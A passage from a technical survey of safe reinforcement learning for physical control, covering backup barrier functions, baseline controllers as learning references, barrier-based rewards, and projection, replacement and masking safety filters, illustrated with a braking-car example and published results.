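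The backup action is therefore always admissible. Setting u = π_b(x) makes the left side zero, and the right side is zero or negative because h_S is never negative along the rollout. Another condition applies to h_B at the end of the rollout. Under the backup action, this end point moves over time as it would under the base controller. Chen and colleagues choose α so that the base controller satisfies the barrier condition throughout the base region, so the backup action also meets the end condition. The backup action respects the actuator limits too, because π_b only outputs available actions.

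At d = 20 and v = 10 with α = 1, the tightest condition for the car comes from the point where it stops. Each extra m/s of current speed moves that point 2.5 metres closer to the wall, so the condition is −2.5(u + 4) ≥ −5.5, or u ≤ −1.8, the same limit as before. The backup action of −4 satisfies this condition, but the filter also allows the car to brake much more gently.

The construction also prevents conflicts between constraints, such as the one between two range limits in Yang and He's drone example. A single rollout must satisfy every limit, so inside the set the backup action meets all the conditions at once. States where the limits truly conflict fall outside the set. Because the current action affects later positions, the designer can normally state a position limit directly, without a high-order chain.

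This method adds computation and makes the controller more cautious. The controller must simulate the rollout and its sensitivity at every step. It can check the rollout at only a finite number of times τ, so it also needs a bound on what might happen between them. The size of the set depends on the backup controller. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) notes that the base region alone may be small compared with the region the specification allows, and a poor backup controller adds little to it.

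Even a good backup controller can make the filter too cautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the filter evaluates safety using the backup manoeuvre rather than the nominal policy's upcoming actions. Suppose a vehicle is swerving around an obstacle and its backup controller brakes in a straight line. The filter may interrupt a safe swerve because braking at that moment would cause a collision.

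Kim and colleagues compare two alternatives that use the same backup controller. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the nominal policy followed by the backup manoeuvre. It executes the nominal action if the simulated trajectory is safe and the backup action otherwise. A method called gatekeeper tries many switching times and follows the nominal policy for as long as a safe switch remains possible. In the example, it could let the vehicle finish the swerve if braking afterwards was safe. Both methods switch between two controllers, whereas a backup CBF can choose an action in between.

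### Learning the backup controller

Designers usually write the backup controller by hand, and it may recover the system from only a small fraction of the states that a better controller could recover it from. Yun and colleagues' framework, PS2-RL, instead trains the backup controller by reinforcement learning, then trains the task policy with the resulting safety filter in place.

The base region surrounds an equilibrium, a state in which the system can remain. The equilibrium is driving along the middle of the lane at 5 m/s for lane keeping and hovering 2 metres above the ground for the quadrotor. A linear controller holds the system there, and a Lyapunov function proves that the system never leaves a small enough ellipsoid around the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't specify how small, so a designer has to check the ellipsoid against the nonlinear dynamics. For lane keeping, the ellipsoid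 extends 21 centimetres to each side and allows about 6 degrees of heading error. In both tasks, the ellipsoid lay well within the safety limits, and the linear controller's actions stayed within the actuator limits.

Outside the base region a neural network takes over. It learns from a value function that satisfies

Q(x, u) = b(x) + β c(x) Q(x′, π(x′)).

Here b is 1 in the base region and 0 elsewhere, c is 1 at safe states outside the base region and 0 elsewhere, x′ is the next state, and β is a discount factor. The value is βᴺ if the controller safely reaches the base region in N steps, and 0 if it fails. For lane keeping, β was 0.92, so the value was 0.43 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.19 for arriving after 20. The best policy therefore takes the quickest safe route to the base region whenever one exists. Designers do not need to add a reward for getting close to the base region, and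 standard algorithms can learn the value because its equation has the same form as an ordinary critic's.

The network does not need to be verified separately. If it performs badly from some state, the rollout from that state fails, so the state is not in the safe set. A training failure therefore makes the set smaller but doesn't make the filter unsafe. This is the main advantage over learning h directly, where an error can lead to a state being classified as safe even though failure from it is unavoidable.

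Yun and colleagues compared the learned backup controller with a hand-designed one, keeping the rest of the method the same. In lane keeping, the learned controller reached the base region within one second from 33% of states, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one. Many of the remaining states need more time or cannot be saved at all. In a separate test, they trained a backup controller with a three-second horizon. At a speed of 5 m/s, its set covered 98% of the states that were safe according to a reachability calculation.

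The quadrotor has ten state variables, too many for such a calculation. Its task was to fly a vertical loop that rises half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling, while doing a full flip. Yun and colleagues tested recovery only from states sampled around this trajectory, so their results do not cover the whole state space. The hand-designed controller recovered from 60% of these states within two seconds, and the learned one from 84%. Close to the ceiling, where the task is hardest, the rates were 35.5% and 69.3%.

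The table shows the share of episodes without a violation and the typical tracking error, again for 10 random seeds with 1,000 test episodes each. The explicit barrier function is the sum-of-squares function for lane keeping and the high-order CBF for the quadrotor.

| Method, from Yun and colleagues | Lane keeping: safe episodes | Sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
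| Explicit barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Backup CBF, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Backup CBF, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the backup controller. The larger safe set let the quadrotor follow the loop with less than half the error. The other comparisons involve several differences at once. For example, the task policy for model predictive shielding was trained without the shield, and Yun and colleagues suspect that its violations came from rapid switching at the boundary. In lane keeping, however, the learned backup increased the speed error from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s. The reward gave much more weight to sideways position than to speed, so the policy traded accuracy in speed for accuracy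 in position.

The 100% figures are mainly a check that the theorem's guarantee holds in the software. Yun and colleagues accepted a starting state only if the backup rollout from it succeeded, which is the condition under which the theorem applies. The tests therefore don't show what happens from starts outside the safe set. All the quadrotor episodes also began within 10 centimetres of the same point along each axis.

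The method handled extra constraints with a moderate increase in computation time. When the researchers added two side walls to the quadrotor task, the number of inequalities in the filter rose from 110 to 312, and the time per decision rose from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds, far below the control step of 20 milliseconds. All episodes were again safe, with a position error of 0.74 metres. However, the ten policies shared one backup controller, so this test does not show how much retraining the backup would change the results.

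The guarantee requires deterministic dynamics that the designer knows exactly. If the real quadrotor is heavier than the model, a rollout that ends safely in simulation may not end safely in flight. Yun and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, using the same dynamics for the filter and the simulated quadrotor, so the results do not show how well it works when the model is wrong. They suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the equations, but the constraints would then be approximate and need extra margins. The derivation also assumes that the rollout varies smoothly with the starting state, which may not hold if the action changes suddenly when the base controller takes over from the network.

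Two papers address some of these restrictions. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses models with unknown parameters that the controller estimates as it runs, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) allows for errors in the estimated state. The base region is a more fundamental requirement, and someone still has to find a state in which the machine can remain indefinitely and prove that a controller can hold it there. This is much easier than certifying the whole safe set, but if the proof is wrong, rollouts that end in the base region do not guarantee safety.

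## The baseline controller as a reference for learning

A baseline controller used as a reference influences what the policy learns but does not have final control over the executed action. Researchers have used such references in five ways. The learner can add a correction to the baseline's action, stay close to the baseline, incorporate the baseline's past corrections, earn reward for satisfying the barrier condition, or compare its running cost with that of a class of safe controllers.

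### Adding a learned correction

In residual learning, the executed action is

u = u_b(x) + π_θ(x),

where u_b is the baseline action and π_θ is the output of a neural network with parameters θ. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) describes the appeal of the method: the baseline handles most of the dynamics, so the network has to learn only what the model left out. Training can also start from a safe policy. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025), the network's output is zero at first, so the initial policy is exactly the certified baseline.

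The first update can undo this safety. With α = 1, a car 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s has to brake at 1.8 m/s² or more. If the baseline brakes at exactly 1.8, any correction that reduces braking is inadmissible. If it brakes at 3, the correction can reduce braking by up to 1.2. A fixed cap of 1.2 would be unreliable because the admissible correction changes with the state. At 14.5 metres and the same speed, the car has to brake at 4 m/s², so a baseline that brakes at 3 is inadmissible even without a correction. A reliable cap would have to use the barrier condition at every state, which would make it a filter. The 2025 paper instead projects the network after each update so that the combined controller remains safe. *Temporal Attention* cites earlier work that shows the need for such a safeguard, in which a safety shield on top of residual learning reached an activation rate of about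 70% on robot arms with many joints.

### Staying close to the baseline

A second approach penalises the policy for departing from the baseline. The learner maximises

E[ Σ γᵏ ( r(x_k, u_k) − w D(π, π_b) ) ],

where D measures the difference between the two controllers' action distributions at x_k and w is a weight. The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions agree.

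The alternative is to average the actions directly:

u = (u_θ + λu_b) / (1 + λ),

where u_θ is the learner's action and λ sets the pull of the baseline. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, call their version CORE-RL. They show that the average minimises ‖u − u_θ‖² + λ‖u − u_b‖², with distances scaled by the exploration noise, so averaging is itself a kind of penalty.

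They mainly wanted to make training more reliable, because the same algorithm can succeed or fail depending on its random seed. They prove that averaging divides the variance that noisy gradients cause in the policy by (1 + λ)², which is 25 for λ = 4. But averaging may also bias the final policy toward the baseline, by up to λ/(1 + λ) of the distance between the baseline and the best policy, which is 80% for λ = 4.

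In their cart-pole test, they designed the baseline from a model whose masses and lengths were wrong by about 60%. Learning went best at λ ≈ 4. Smaller values gave poor, widely varying results, while larger values gave consistent results that were limited by the baseline. Training with the penalty instead of the average gave lower reward and high variance, although the two have the same optimum. This is probably because averaging changes the actions from the first step, whereas a penalty has no effect until training has changed the network.

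Averaging the baseline's action with the learner's is guaranteed to give an admissible action only if both actions are admissible. Suppose the baseline brakes the car at 1.8 m/s², exactly the limit, and the learner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The equal-weight mean is +0.1 m/s², so the car speeds up when it has to brake. No finite weight λ on this baseline action would make the average admissible. If the baseline action were −3 m/s², λ would have to be at least 3.2, and with full braking it would have to be at least 1.2.

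A large λ also takes away most of the learner's control. With λ = 4 and a baseline action of −3, a learner that can propose any action from −5 to 5 can move the executed action only between −3.4 and −1.4, and part of that range is still inadmissible.

CORE-RL has a different kind of guarantee. It uses a baseline that engineers designed to withstand disturbances, and treats the learner's deviations from that baseline as another disturbance. If these deviations and the model's errors are bounded, the state converges to a ball around the target and stays there. The ball's radius has the form A + B/(1 + λ), where A comes from model error and does not shrink as λ grows. The guarantee implies safety only if the ball fits inside the safe set.

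*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several uses of a safe controller on four simulated tasks. The table shows the average number of safety violations over five random seeds.

| Method, from Cao and colleagues | Cart-pole | Glucose control | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
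| Residual learning | 16 | 48 | 1,259 | 523 |
| Weighted average, weight learned for reward | 40 | 0 | 47,150 | 961 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Residual learning reduced violations on three of the tasks but did not eliminate them on any. The weighted average did far worse on the quadrotor than learning without a baseline, though its results varied so much between seeds that the figure is only a rough indication. The weight on the baseline was trained for reward alone, and violations rose sharply as it fell.

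AutoSafe, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, also averages, but its weight on the baseline depends on the distance from danger:

w = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

The margin m is 1 deep inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary, and training adjusts the sharpness p. Halfway to the boundary, the baseline's weight w is 27% for p = 2 and 5% for p = 6, so a larger p leaves the learner in control for longer. At the boundary, w is 1 and the baseline takes over. The assurance of safety therefore comes from the baseline fallback, while the averaging makes the transition gradual. The gradual transition also seems to help, because the same baseline with an abrupt switch had 50 violations on the quadrotor, though almost none on the other tasks.

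### RL-CBF: learning from past corrections

RL-CBF, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2019, is the historical starting point for barrier functions as a guide to model-free learning. (*CBF-RL*, from 2025, is a different method.) Its authors begin with a simpler design, in which the executed action in round k of training is

u_k(x) = u_θk(x) + c_k(x).

Here u_θk is the learner's action and c_k is the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. This design is safe, but the learner keeps updating a policy that was never executed. Cheng and colleagues describe a learner that proposes driving into an obstacle while the filter steers the car around it. The next policy should be a variation on the detour, because that is what the car did, but an ordinary update produces a variation on the collision course.

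The same waste occurs with the car and the wall, where the filter corrects a proposal of +2 by −3.8, so the car brakes at 1.8. If the next policy proposes +1.9 or +2.1, the car still brakes at 1.8, and the learner gets no information about how those two proposals differ or about braking harder.

RL-CBF adds all earlier corrections to the new proposal:

u_k(x) = u_θk(x) + [ c_0(x) + c_1(x) + … + c_(k−1)(x) ] + c_k(x).

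In the second round, a learner that still outputs +2 at this state proposes 2 − 3.8 = −1.8, which needs no further correction. If exploration changes its output to +1.7, the proposal is −2.1, which also passes unchanged, and the learner observes the effect of braking a little harder. Learning therefore continues from the behaviour the machine last executed.

Computing the sum exactly would be impractical. Each correction depends on the policy of its own round, so the controller would have to store every earlier network and solve a QP for each one at every step. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second network, u_φ, to predict the accumulated correction. Each round then has four steps:

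1. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates u_θ from the previous round's experience.
2. The second network learns to reproduce the total corrections recorded at the states visited in that round.
3. At every control step, a QP finds the smallest further correction that makes u_θ + u_φ admissible, and the machine executes the result.
4. The algorithm records the states, actions, rewards and corrections, and updates its model of the dynamics.

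Cheng and colleagues use the discrete barrier condition, which usually leads to a nonlinear optimisation. They avoid this by using only functions that are linear in the state, h = pᵀx + q, so the next value of h is linear in the action. This restriction gives the safe set flat sides.

An error in u_φ does not affect the safety guarantee, because the QP corrects whatever the two networks propose. The guarantee still depends on the slack being zero and on a statistical margin for model error. The guarantee on performance is much weaker. When the learning algorithm is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy, Cheng and colleagues prove that

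J(u_k − c_k) ≥ J(u_(k−1)) − 2γMδ / (1 − γ)².

M is the largest expected gain or loss in any state from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one, and δ limits how much the policy can change. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies Mδ by 19,800, so it can allow a large drop in return.

The bound also applies to u_k − c_k, the controller without its last correction, rather than to u_k, the controller that acts. Cheng and colleagues consider this a minor problem because c_k soon shrinks to zero as the proposals become safe. But the bound assumes the exact sum of corrections, and they acknowledge that it may not hold when a network approximates the sum. The practical version of RL-CBF therefore has a safety guarantee but no performance guarantee.

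They first tested RL-CBF on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's model overstated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. They combined RL-CBF with TRPO and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and compared each combination with the algorithm alone. Both RL-CBF versions stayed within the limit throughout training and quickly came close to the best possible reward. The algorithms alone broke the limit badly while learning and reached a comparable policy only in some runs. Under the first policy, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region, as expected of a filter that makes the smallest possible correction. By the last round, the filter no longer had to intervene.

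The 40% error was in a helpful direction. The modelled pendulum needs almost twice as much torque as the real one to stay at a given angle, so a filter that relied on this model would apply too much corrective torque. A model that was too light would have been a harder test. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because it assumes that the model's error depends only on the state, whereas a wrong mass or length also changes the effect of the torque.

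The second test was a simulated line of five cars, in which the learner controlled the acceleration of the fourth. It had to save fuel and keep at least 2 metres from its neighbours. The reward also discouraged gaps under 3 metres. The model ignored drag and described the other drivers inaccurately, and every car's acceleration included random noise. Neither version of RL-CBF violated the 2-metre limit. With TRPO or DDPG alone, almost every trial had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never found a good policy with or without the filter, but the filtered version stayed safe, so safety did not depend on successful learning.

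Both experiments compare RL-CBF with algorithms that have no filter. They are good evidence that the complete system works better than unaided learning, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from absorbing past corrections and how much from the filter itself. A comparison with the simpler design would have shown this.

### When the baseline is poor

The main objection to a reference is that it can hold the learner back, since a baseline is usually far from optimal and a learner that stays close to it inherits its faults. In *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) measured how much several methods improved on the baseline they started from. In one task, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and the baseline was a potential field. In the other, a robot arm had to reach a point while keeping its joints in positions from which the hand could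 move easily in any direction. The baseline moved the hand straight to the point, regardless of the joint positions.

| Method, from Rana and colleagues | Improvement on baseline, navigation | Improvement on baseline, reaching |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 21% | Failed to learn |
| CORE-RL | 42% | Failed to learn |
| Residual learning | 95% | 110% |
| Preset handover from baseline to policy | 109% | 229% |
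| Bayesian controller fusion | 116% | 282% |

The methods that tied the policy most closely to the baseline performed worst. Residual learning did about as well as the other methods in navigation but much worse in reaching. Rana and colleagues suspect that it is hard to make the large changes a very poor baseline needs through a correction. In Cao and colleagues' glucose task, residual learning also earned much less reward than learning with no baseline.

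One reply is to let the baseline's influence depend on how much the learner knows. Bayesian controller fusion, the method that Rana and colleagues propose, treats each controller's output as a normal distribution and multiplies the two. The result is another normal distribution, with mean

μ = (μ_π σ_b² + μ_b σ_π²) / (σ_b² + σ_π²),

where μ_π and σ_π are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's action, and μ_b and σ_b are those of the baseline's. The more certain controller therefore has more influence. To estimate the policy's uncertainty, the method trains ten policies and combines their outputs, so σ_π is large where they disagree. In one navigation experiment with a fixed start and goal, this method had no collisions during training, while all the other methods that used the baseline had several.

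A policy's uncertainty does not measure how dangerous its action is. Suppose the car's baseline proposes −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner proposes +2 with a standard deviation of 3. The fused mean is −2.5, which is admissible, but the fused standard deviation is 0.95, so about 23% of sampled actions still brake too little. If the learner's standard deviation falls to 0.5 while its proposal stays at +2, the fused mean rises to +1, so a learner with low uncertainty can override the baseline even when its proposal is unsafe.

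The designer also has to choose σ_b. In the navigation task, where actions ranged from −1 to 1, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. With much smaller values, the baseline dominated and the policy failed to learn. With values above 1, the baseline had too little influence to help. Even a baseline that drove straight at the goal and ignored obstacles sped up learning, and the policy eventually surpassed it. However, that baseline's collisions would make it unsuitable for training a real robot.

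Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, consider baselines that may themselves break the safety constraint, such as a recording of a human driver. Their algorithm first updates the policy to increase reward. It then moves the policy to within a distance ℓ of the baseline and finally to the nearest policy that meets the cost budget d. The distance starts small. Whenever the reward falls or the cost rises, the algorithm increases it:

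ℓ ← ℓ + v (J_C − d)²,

where J_C is the policy's expected cost and v is a constant. The baseline thus has a strong influence at first, and the learner gains freedom when staying close to it stops helping.

Yang and colleagues compared this method with a penalty of fixed weight and with one that fades on a schedule. In a car-racing task with a poor human demonstration, the fixed penalty kept pulling the policy toward the demonstration, while the fading penalty improved the reward slowly and led to more violations. Only their method met the budget in all the tasks they report. In another task, where the learner had to move around a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, an adjustable distance earned 2.3 times as much reward as a fixed one. However, ℓ is not guaranteed to grow enough to include the best policy, and the budget limits only the average cost, so single runs may still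 be unsafe.

These replies largely answer the objection about performance, since a learner can benefit from a poor baseline if it is free to deviate from it. But that freedom also removes any protection the baseline provided, so none of these methods ensures that each executed action is admissible.

### Rewarding admissible actions

The barrier condition can guide learning even if no baseline controller ever acts. Let

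ψ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)),

which is zero or positive exactly when u satisfies the condition. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, turn this number into a reward:

r_safe = −min(1, max(0, −ψ/ψ₀)).

The reward is zero for any action that satisfies the condition, becomes more negative as the violation grows, and stops at −1 when the violation reaches the threshold ψ₀. For the car at 20 metres and 10 m/s, ψ = −4.5 − 2.5u. With ψ₀ = 5, the reward is 0 for braking at 1.8 m/s², −0.4 for braking at 1 m/s², and −1 for accelerating at 2 m/s². The learner receives this signal while the car can still stop. A penalty on short distances would be cruder, since it treats a parked car and a speeding one alike.

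Xu and Alrifaee trained small simulated vehicles to cross a four-way intersection. Distance has relative degree two for these vehicles, so Xu and Alrifaee's version of ψ uses the first two derivatives of h to estimate its change over a control step. It also depends on the actions of both vehicles in each pair. They compared the barrier reward with a penalty on short distances and a penalty on the predicted time to collision. The score was the number of successful crossings minus collisions over 60 seconds, with a small deduction for uncomfortable driving.

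Averaged over all the settings tested, the barrier reward scored 7.2, the time-to-collision penalty −2.3 and the distance penalty −2.8. With the best setting for each, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5. The barrier reward's main advantage over the time-to-collision penalty was therefore that it was easier to tune. Even this comparison depends on the ranges tested, because the barrier reward had one safety setting and the other two had two each.

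The policies acted without a filter, but Xu and Alrifaee calculated how strongly one would have corrected each policy. The activation degree was 1.3% for their best policy, compared with 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance. The barrier reward had taught the policy to satisfy most of the condition, but collisions could still occur, and a score of 8.5 does not show how many did. The vehicles can stop from their top speed of 1 m/s within 10 centimetres, so the test provides little evidence about heavier or faster ones.

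A barrier reward can also fail completely. In Guerrier, Soma and colleagues' *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Near the obstacle, the reward version of their method subtracted

|v_safe − v_des| + |u_safe − u_θ|,

where v_safe and u_safe are the speed and turning rate that a barrier-based controller would have chosen, v_des is the robot's normal speed and u_θ is the learner's turning rate. After 5 million steps, the policy had learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle.

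Near the obstacle, another version executed a weighted average of the barrier controller's action and the learner's, with the barrier controller's weight falling to zero during training. This policy learned to do both. The task was unusually hard to learn without help, because collisions did not end an episode and a robot inside the obstacle kept losing points. The task reward came only at the goal, whereas Xu and Alrifaee also rewarded progress at every step. This may explain why a barrier reward was enough in their study and useless in this one.

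Kushwaha and Biron reach a similar conclusion about barrier rewards in general. These rewards can improve learning by steering exploration away from unsafe states, but violations remain possible, particularly early in training or in unfamiliar conditions. As with other penalties, the result depends on choosing the weight well.

Vu (2026), in *Safety-Critical Koopman-MPC-Initialized Practical Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning…*, includes a barrier function in the learner's cost and uses a baseline controller as the starting point for learning. The baseline is a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead, and its model is fitted to data. Vu chooses the learner's initial weights from this controller because random weights would produce random actions and could destabilise the system before learning had any effect. The method's proof of stability and safety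 is more ambitious than anything in the experiments on barrier rewards, but Vu illustrates it with a single example.

### Measuring regret against safe controllers

A class of safe controllers can also serve as a benchmark without influencing the learner's actions. Regret is the total extra cost a learner incurs while learning, compared with the best controller in the class. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average extra cost per step approaches zero.

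The result depends on the class. Schiffer and Janson (2026), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study the simplest case, a system with one state variable and one input:

x_(t+1) = ax_t + bu_t + noise.

The learner does not know a or b. It pays qx² + ru² at each step, so it should keep x near zero with little effort, and the expected next state, ax + bu, must stay between a lower limit D_L and an upper limit D_U. After T steps, the regret is

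R(T) = Σ (qx_t² + ru_t²) − the expected total cost of the best controller in the class.

Earlier work compared the learner with the best safe linear controller, u = −Kx. This can be a very weak standard. A linear controller has to react equally strongly on both sides of zero, even if one limit is much closer than the other. If the noise is unbounded, the only safe linear controller is the one with K = a/b, which applies enough control at every step to cancel the whole deviation, regardless of the effort.

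Schiffer and Janson use truncated linear controllers instead. Such a controller applies −Kx if the expected next state would be within the limits, and otherwise moves the expected next state exactly to the limit it would have crossed:

u = −Kx if D_L ≤ (a − bK)x ≤ D_U,

u = (D_U − ax)/b if (a − bK)x > D_U,

u = (D_L − ax)/b if (a − bK)x < D_L.

The truncated controller is the nearest-action rule with −Kx as its reference. Suppose x is a room's temperature in degrees above the target, a = b = 1, K = 0.2, and the limits are −1 and 3. At x = 5, the linear action of −1 would leave the room at an expected 4 degrees above the target, which exceeds the upper limit, so the truncated controller applies −2. The only safe linear controller under unbounded noise would apply −5.

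Schiffer and Janson prove that their algorithm is safe with high probability and that its regret grows roughly as √T, compared with T^(2/3) in the earlier work. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret after a million steps is 1,000 instead of 10,000, even though it is measured against a stronger benchmark. No algorithm can do better than √T in general, because that is the best possible rate even without safety constraints.

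The constraints can even speed up learning. Under a linear controller, u is always the same multiple of x, so the data determine only a − bK, not a and b separately. Truncation breaks this proportion whenever a limit takes effect, so the learner can estimate both values with less added random exploration. If the limits rarely take effect, the problem is close to the unconstrained one, for which √T was already achievable.

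These results require linear dynamics and a single state variable, whereas the earlier bounds hold for systems with several. The safety condition applies only to the expected next state, so a large random disturbance can still push the actual state past a limit. If the noise is bounded, a designer can prevent this by tightening the limits by the size of the largest disturbance.

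## Three ways to enforce the admissible set on a learned policy

With only a reference, a poorly trained policy can still send a dangerous action to the actuators. A safety filter between the policy and the actuators checks every proposed action, both during and after training, and its guarantee does not depend on what the policy has learned. RL-CBF uses both devices, with the sum of past corrections as the reference and the QP that makes the last correction as the filter.

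### The definition of a safety filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a filter by two conditions. If F(x, u) is the executed action when the policy proposes u in state x, and K(x) is the set of admissible actions, then

- F(x, u) is in K(x) for every nominal action u, and
- F(x, u) = u whenever u is already in K(x).

The first condition keeps the system safe under any policy, and the second rules out needless corrections. A controller that always brakes the car at full force meets only the first.

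Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it permits every action that keeps the system inside the largest set in which it can stay safe forever. A filter based on a particular h and α usually permits fewer of these actions. For the car at 20 metres and 10 m/s, the barrier condition with α = 1 allows only accelerations from −5 to −1.8 m/s². A perfect filter with a control step of 0.1 seconds would permit every acceleration up to 5 m/s², because the car could still stop in time after that step.

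A perfect filter provably does not lower the best return a safe policy can earn. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best one is still available. Every filtered policy is also safe, so none can earn more than the best safe policy. This holds however the filter corrects inadmissible actions, but the type of correction still affects how easily the policy learns and how the machine moves during learning.

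*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 published methods into three types. Projection executes the admissible action nearest to the nominal one, replacement substitutes an action from another source, and masking lets the policy choose only among admissible actions. The table applies each type to the car at 20 metres and 10 m/s, with actions in m/s². The mask here maps the policy's full range, from −5 to 5, into the admissible range.

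| Nominal action | Projection | Replacement by full braking | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1.8 | −5 | −2.8 |
| −1 | −1.8 | −5 | −3.7 |
| −3 | −3 | −3 | −4.4 |

This mask changes even the admissible proposal of −3, so it does not meet the second condition. The network's output now selects a position within the admissible set instead of giving the action directly, and the policy can still reach every admissible action by changing its output.

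### Projection

Projection requires an explicit description of K(x) and solves an optimisation problem at every control step. With linear constraints, this problem is the quadratic program described earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes projection as particularly common in continuous control. Projection suits discrete actions less well because there may be no meaningful distance between actions such as "change lane" and "brake".

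If K(x) is empty, the designer needs slack or a backup controller. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could make the program infeasible even where the theory guarantees a solution. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) uses a backup controller when the policy cannot satisfy its safety and stability constraints together. The backup keeps the barrier conditions as constraints but moves the stability condition into the objective, so that safety takes priority.

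When K(x) is non-convex, a slight change in the nominal action can cause a large change in the nearest admissible action. For example, if a vehicle can steer left or right around an obstacle but not straight ahead, its steering can jump from one side to the other. A numerical solver may also return an action on the side farther from the nominal action.

Projection also concentrates the executed actions on the boundary of K(x). If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, about 82% of them become exactly −1.8. This is an example of action aliasing, which the next section covers. Krasowski and colleagues add that an action on the boundary often leaves a smaller admissible set at the next step. If the policy keeps proposing +2, the car's admissible range shrinks from [−5, −1.8] to about [−5, −2.9] within a second. A second of full braking would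 instead have widened it to [−5, 1.9].

### Replacement

A replacement filter needs only a test of whether the nominal action is admissible and one admissible action to use if it is not. It therefore works with discrete and continuous actions, and K(x) may have any shape. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that methods that correct an action after the policy selects it often need less computation than masking, because they only have to find one safe action.

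The replacement action can come from a backup controller or from random draws. When the car's admissible range is [−5, −1.8], a uniform draw from all possible accelerations is admissible 32% of the time, so the filter needs about three draws on average. At the boundary of the safe set, where the range is [−5, −4], it needs ten draws on average. A backup controller takes the same time in every state, so it is better when time is short.

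If K(x) is empty, a backup controller still outputs an action, but it can only limit the harm. *FAITH* (2026), which proposes a filter for robots with many joints, gives the example of a robot that must stay out of a forbidden region while someone pushes it. If the push is too hard, the robot lets itself fall away from the region while protecting its head and hands.

The main drawback of replacement is that the executed action may have little to do with the task, but a large correction also leaves a larger margin for error. Krasowski and colleagues cite an argument by Fisac and colleagues that this margin makes steering directly away from danger work better than projection on real machines with uncertain dynamics.

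### Masking

Masking requires knowing all, or at least a large part, of the admissible set. This is simple with discrete actions, because the filter can test every action, set the probability of the inadmissible ones to zero and rescale the rest. An algorithm that trains a critic must also consider only admissible actions when it estimates the best next action. The computation grows in proportion to the number of actions.

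In small discrete problems, the designer can do this work in advance. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every state-action pair before training. In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. Shielded agents with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high reward early and had few violations, while an unshielded agent continued to have violations throughout training.

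Continuous masking needs a set with a convenient shape. Krasowski and colleagues' version works only if K(x) is a box with the same centre as U. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extend masking to other convex sets in three ways:

- The ray mask moves each action along a straight line toward the centre of K(x), by an amount that makes the full range fit inside.
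- The generator mask describes K(x) as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with each weight between −1 and 1, and the policy chooses the weights.
- The distributional mask cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside K(x) and draws from the rest.

If K(x) is empty, the masked policy has no action to choose, so masking also needs a backup. A set with only one or two actions is nearly as bad for learning, because the policy cannot explore. Stolz and colleagues leave sets made of separate parts, such as the two ways around an obstacle, to future work.

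### Which type works best

Krasowski and colleagues ran the first benchmark of all three types of filter. The tasks were to balance an inverted pendulum and to hold a quadrotor, confined to a vertical plane, at a fixed point despite bounded disturbances. They used the same safe set for all three filters, combined each filter with five learning algorithms, two of them for discrete actions, and trained every combination with ten random seeds. The replacement filter drew its actions at random from the admissible set.

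No filtered learner violated the limits, but the unfiltered ones still did after training converged. On the quadrotor, which showed the differences more clearly, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

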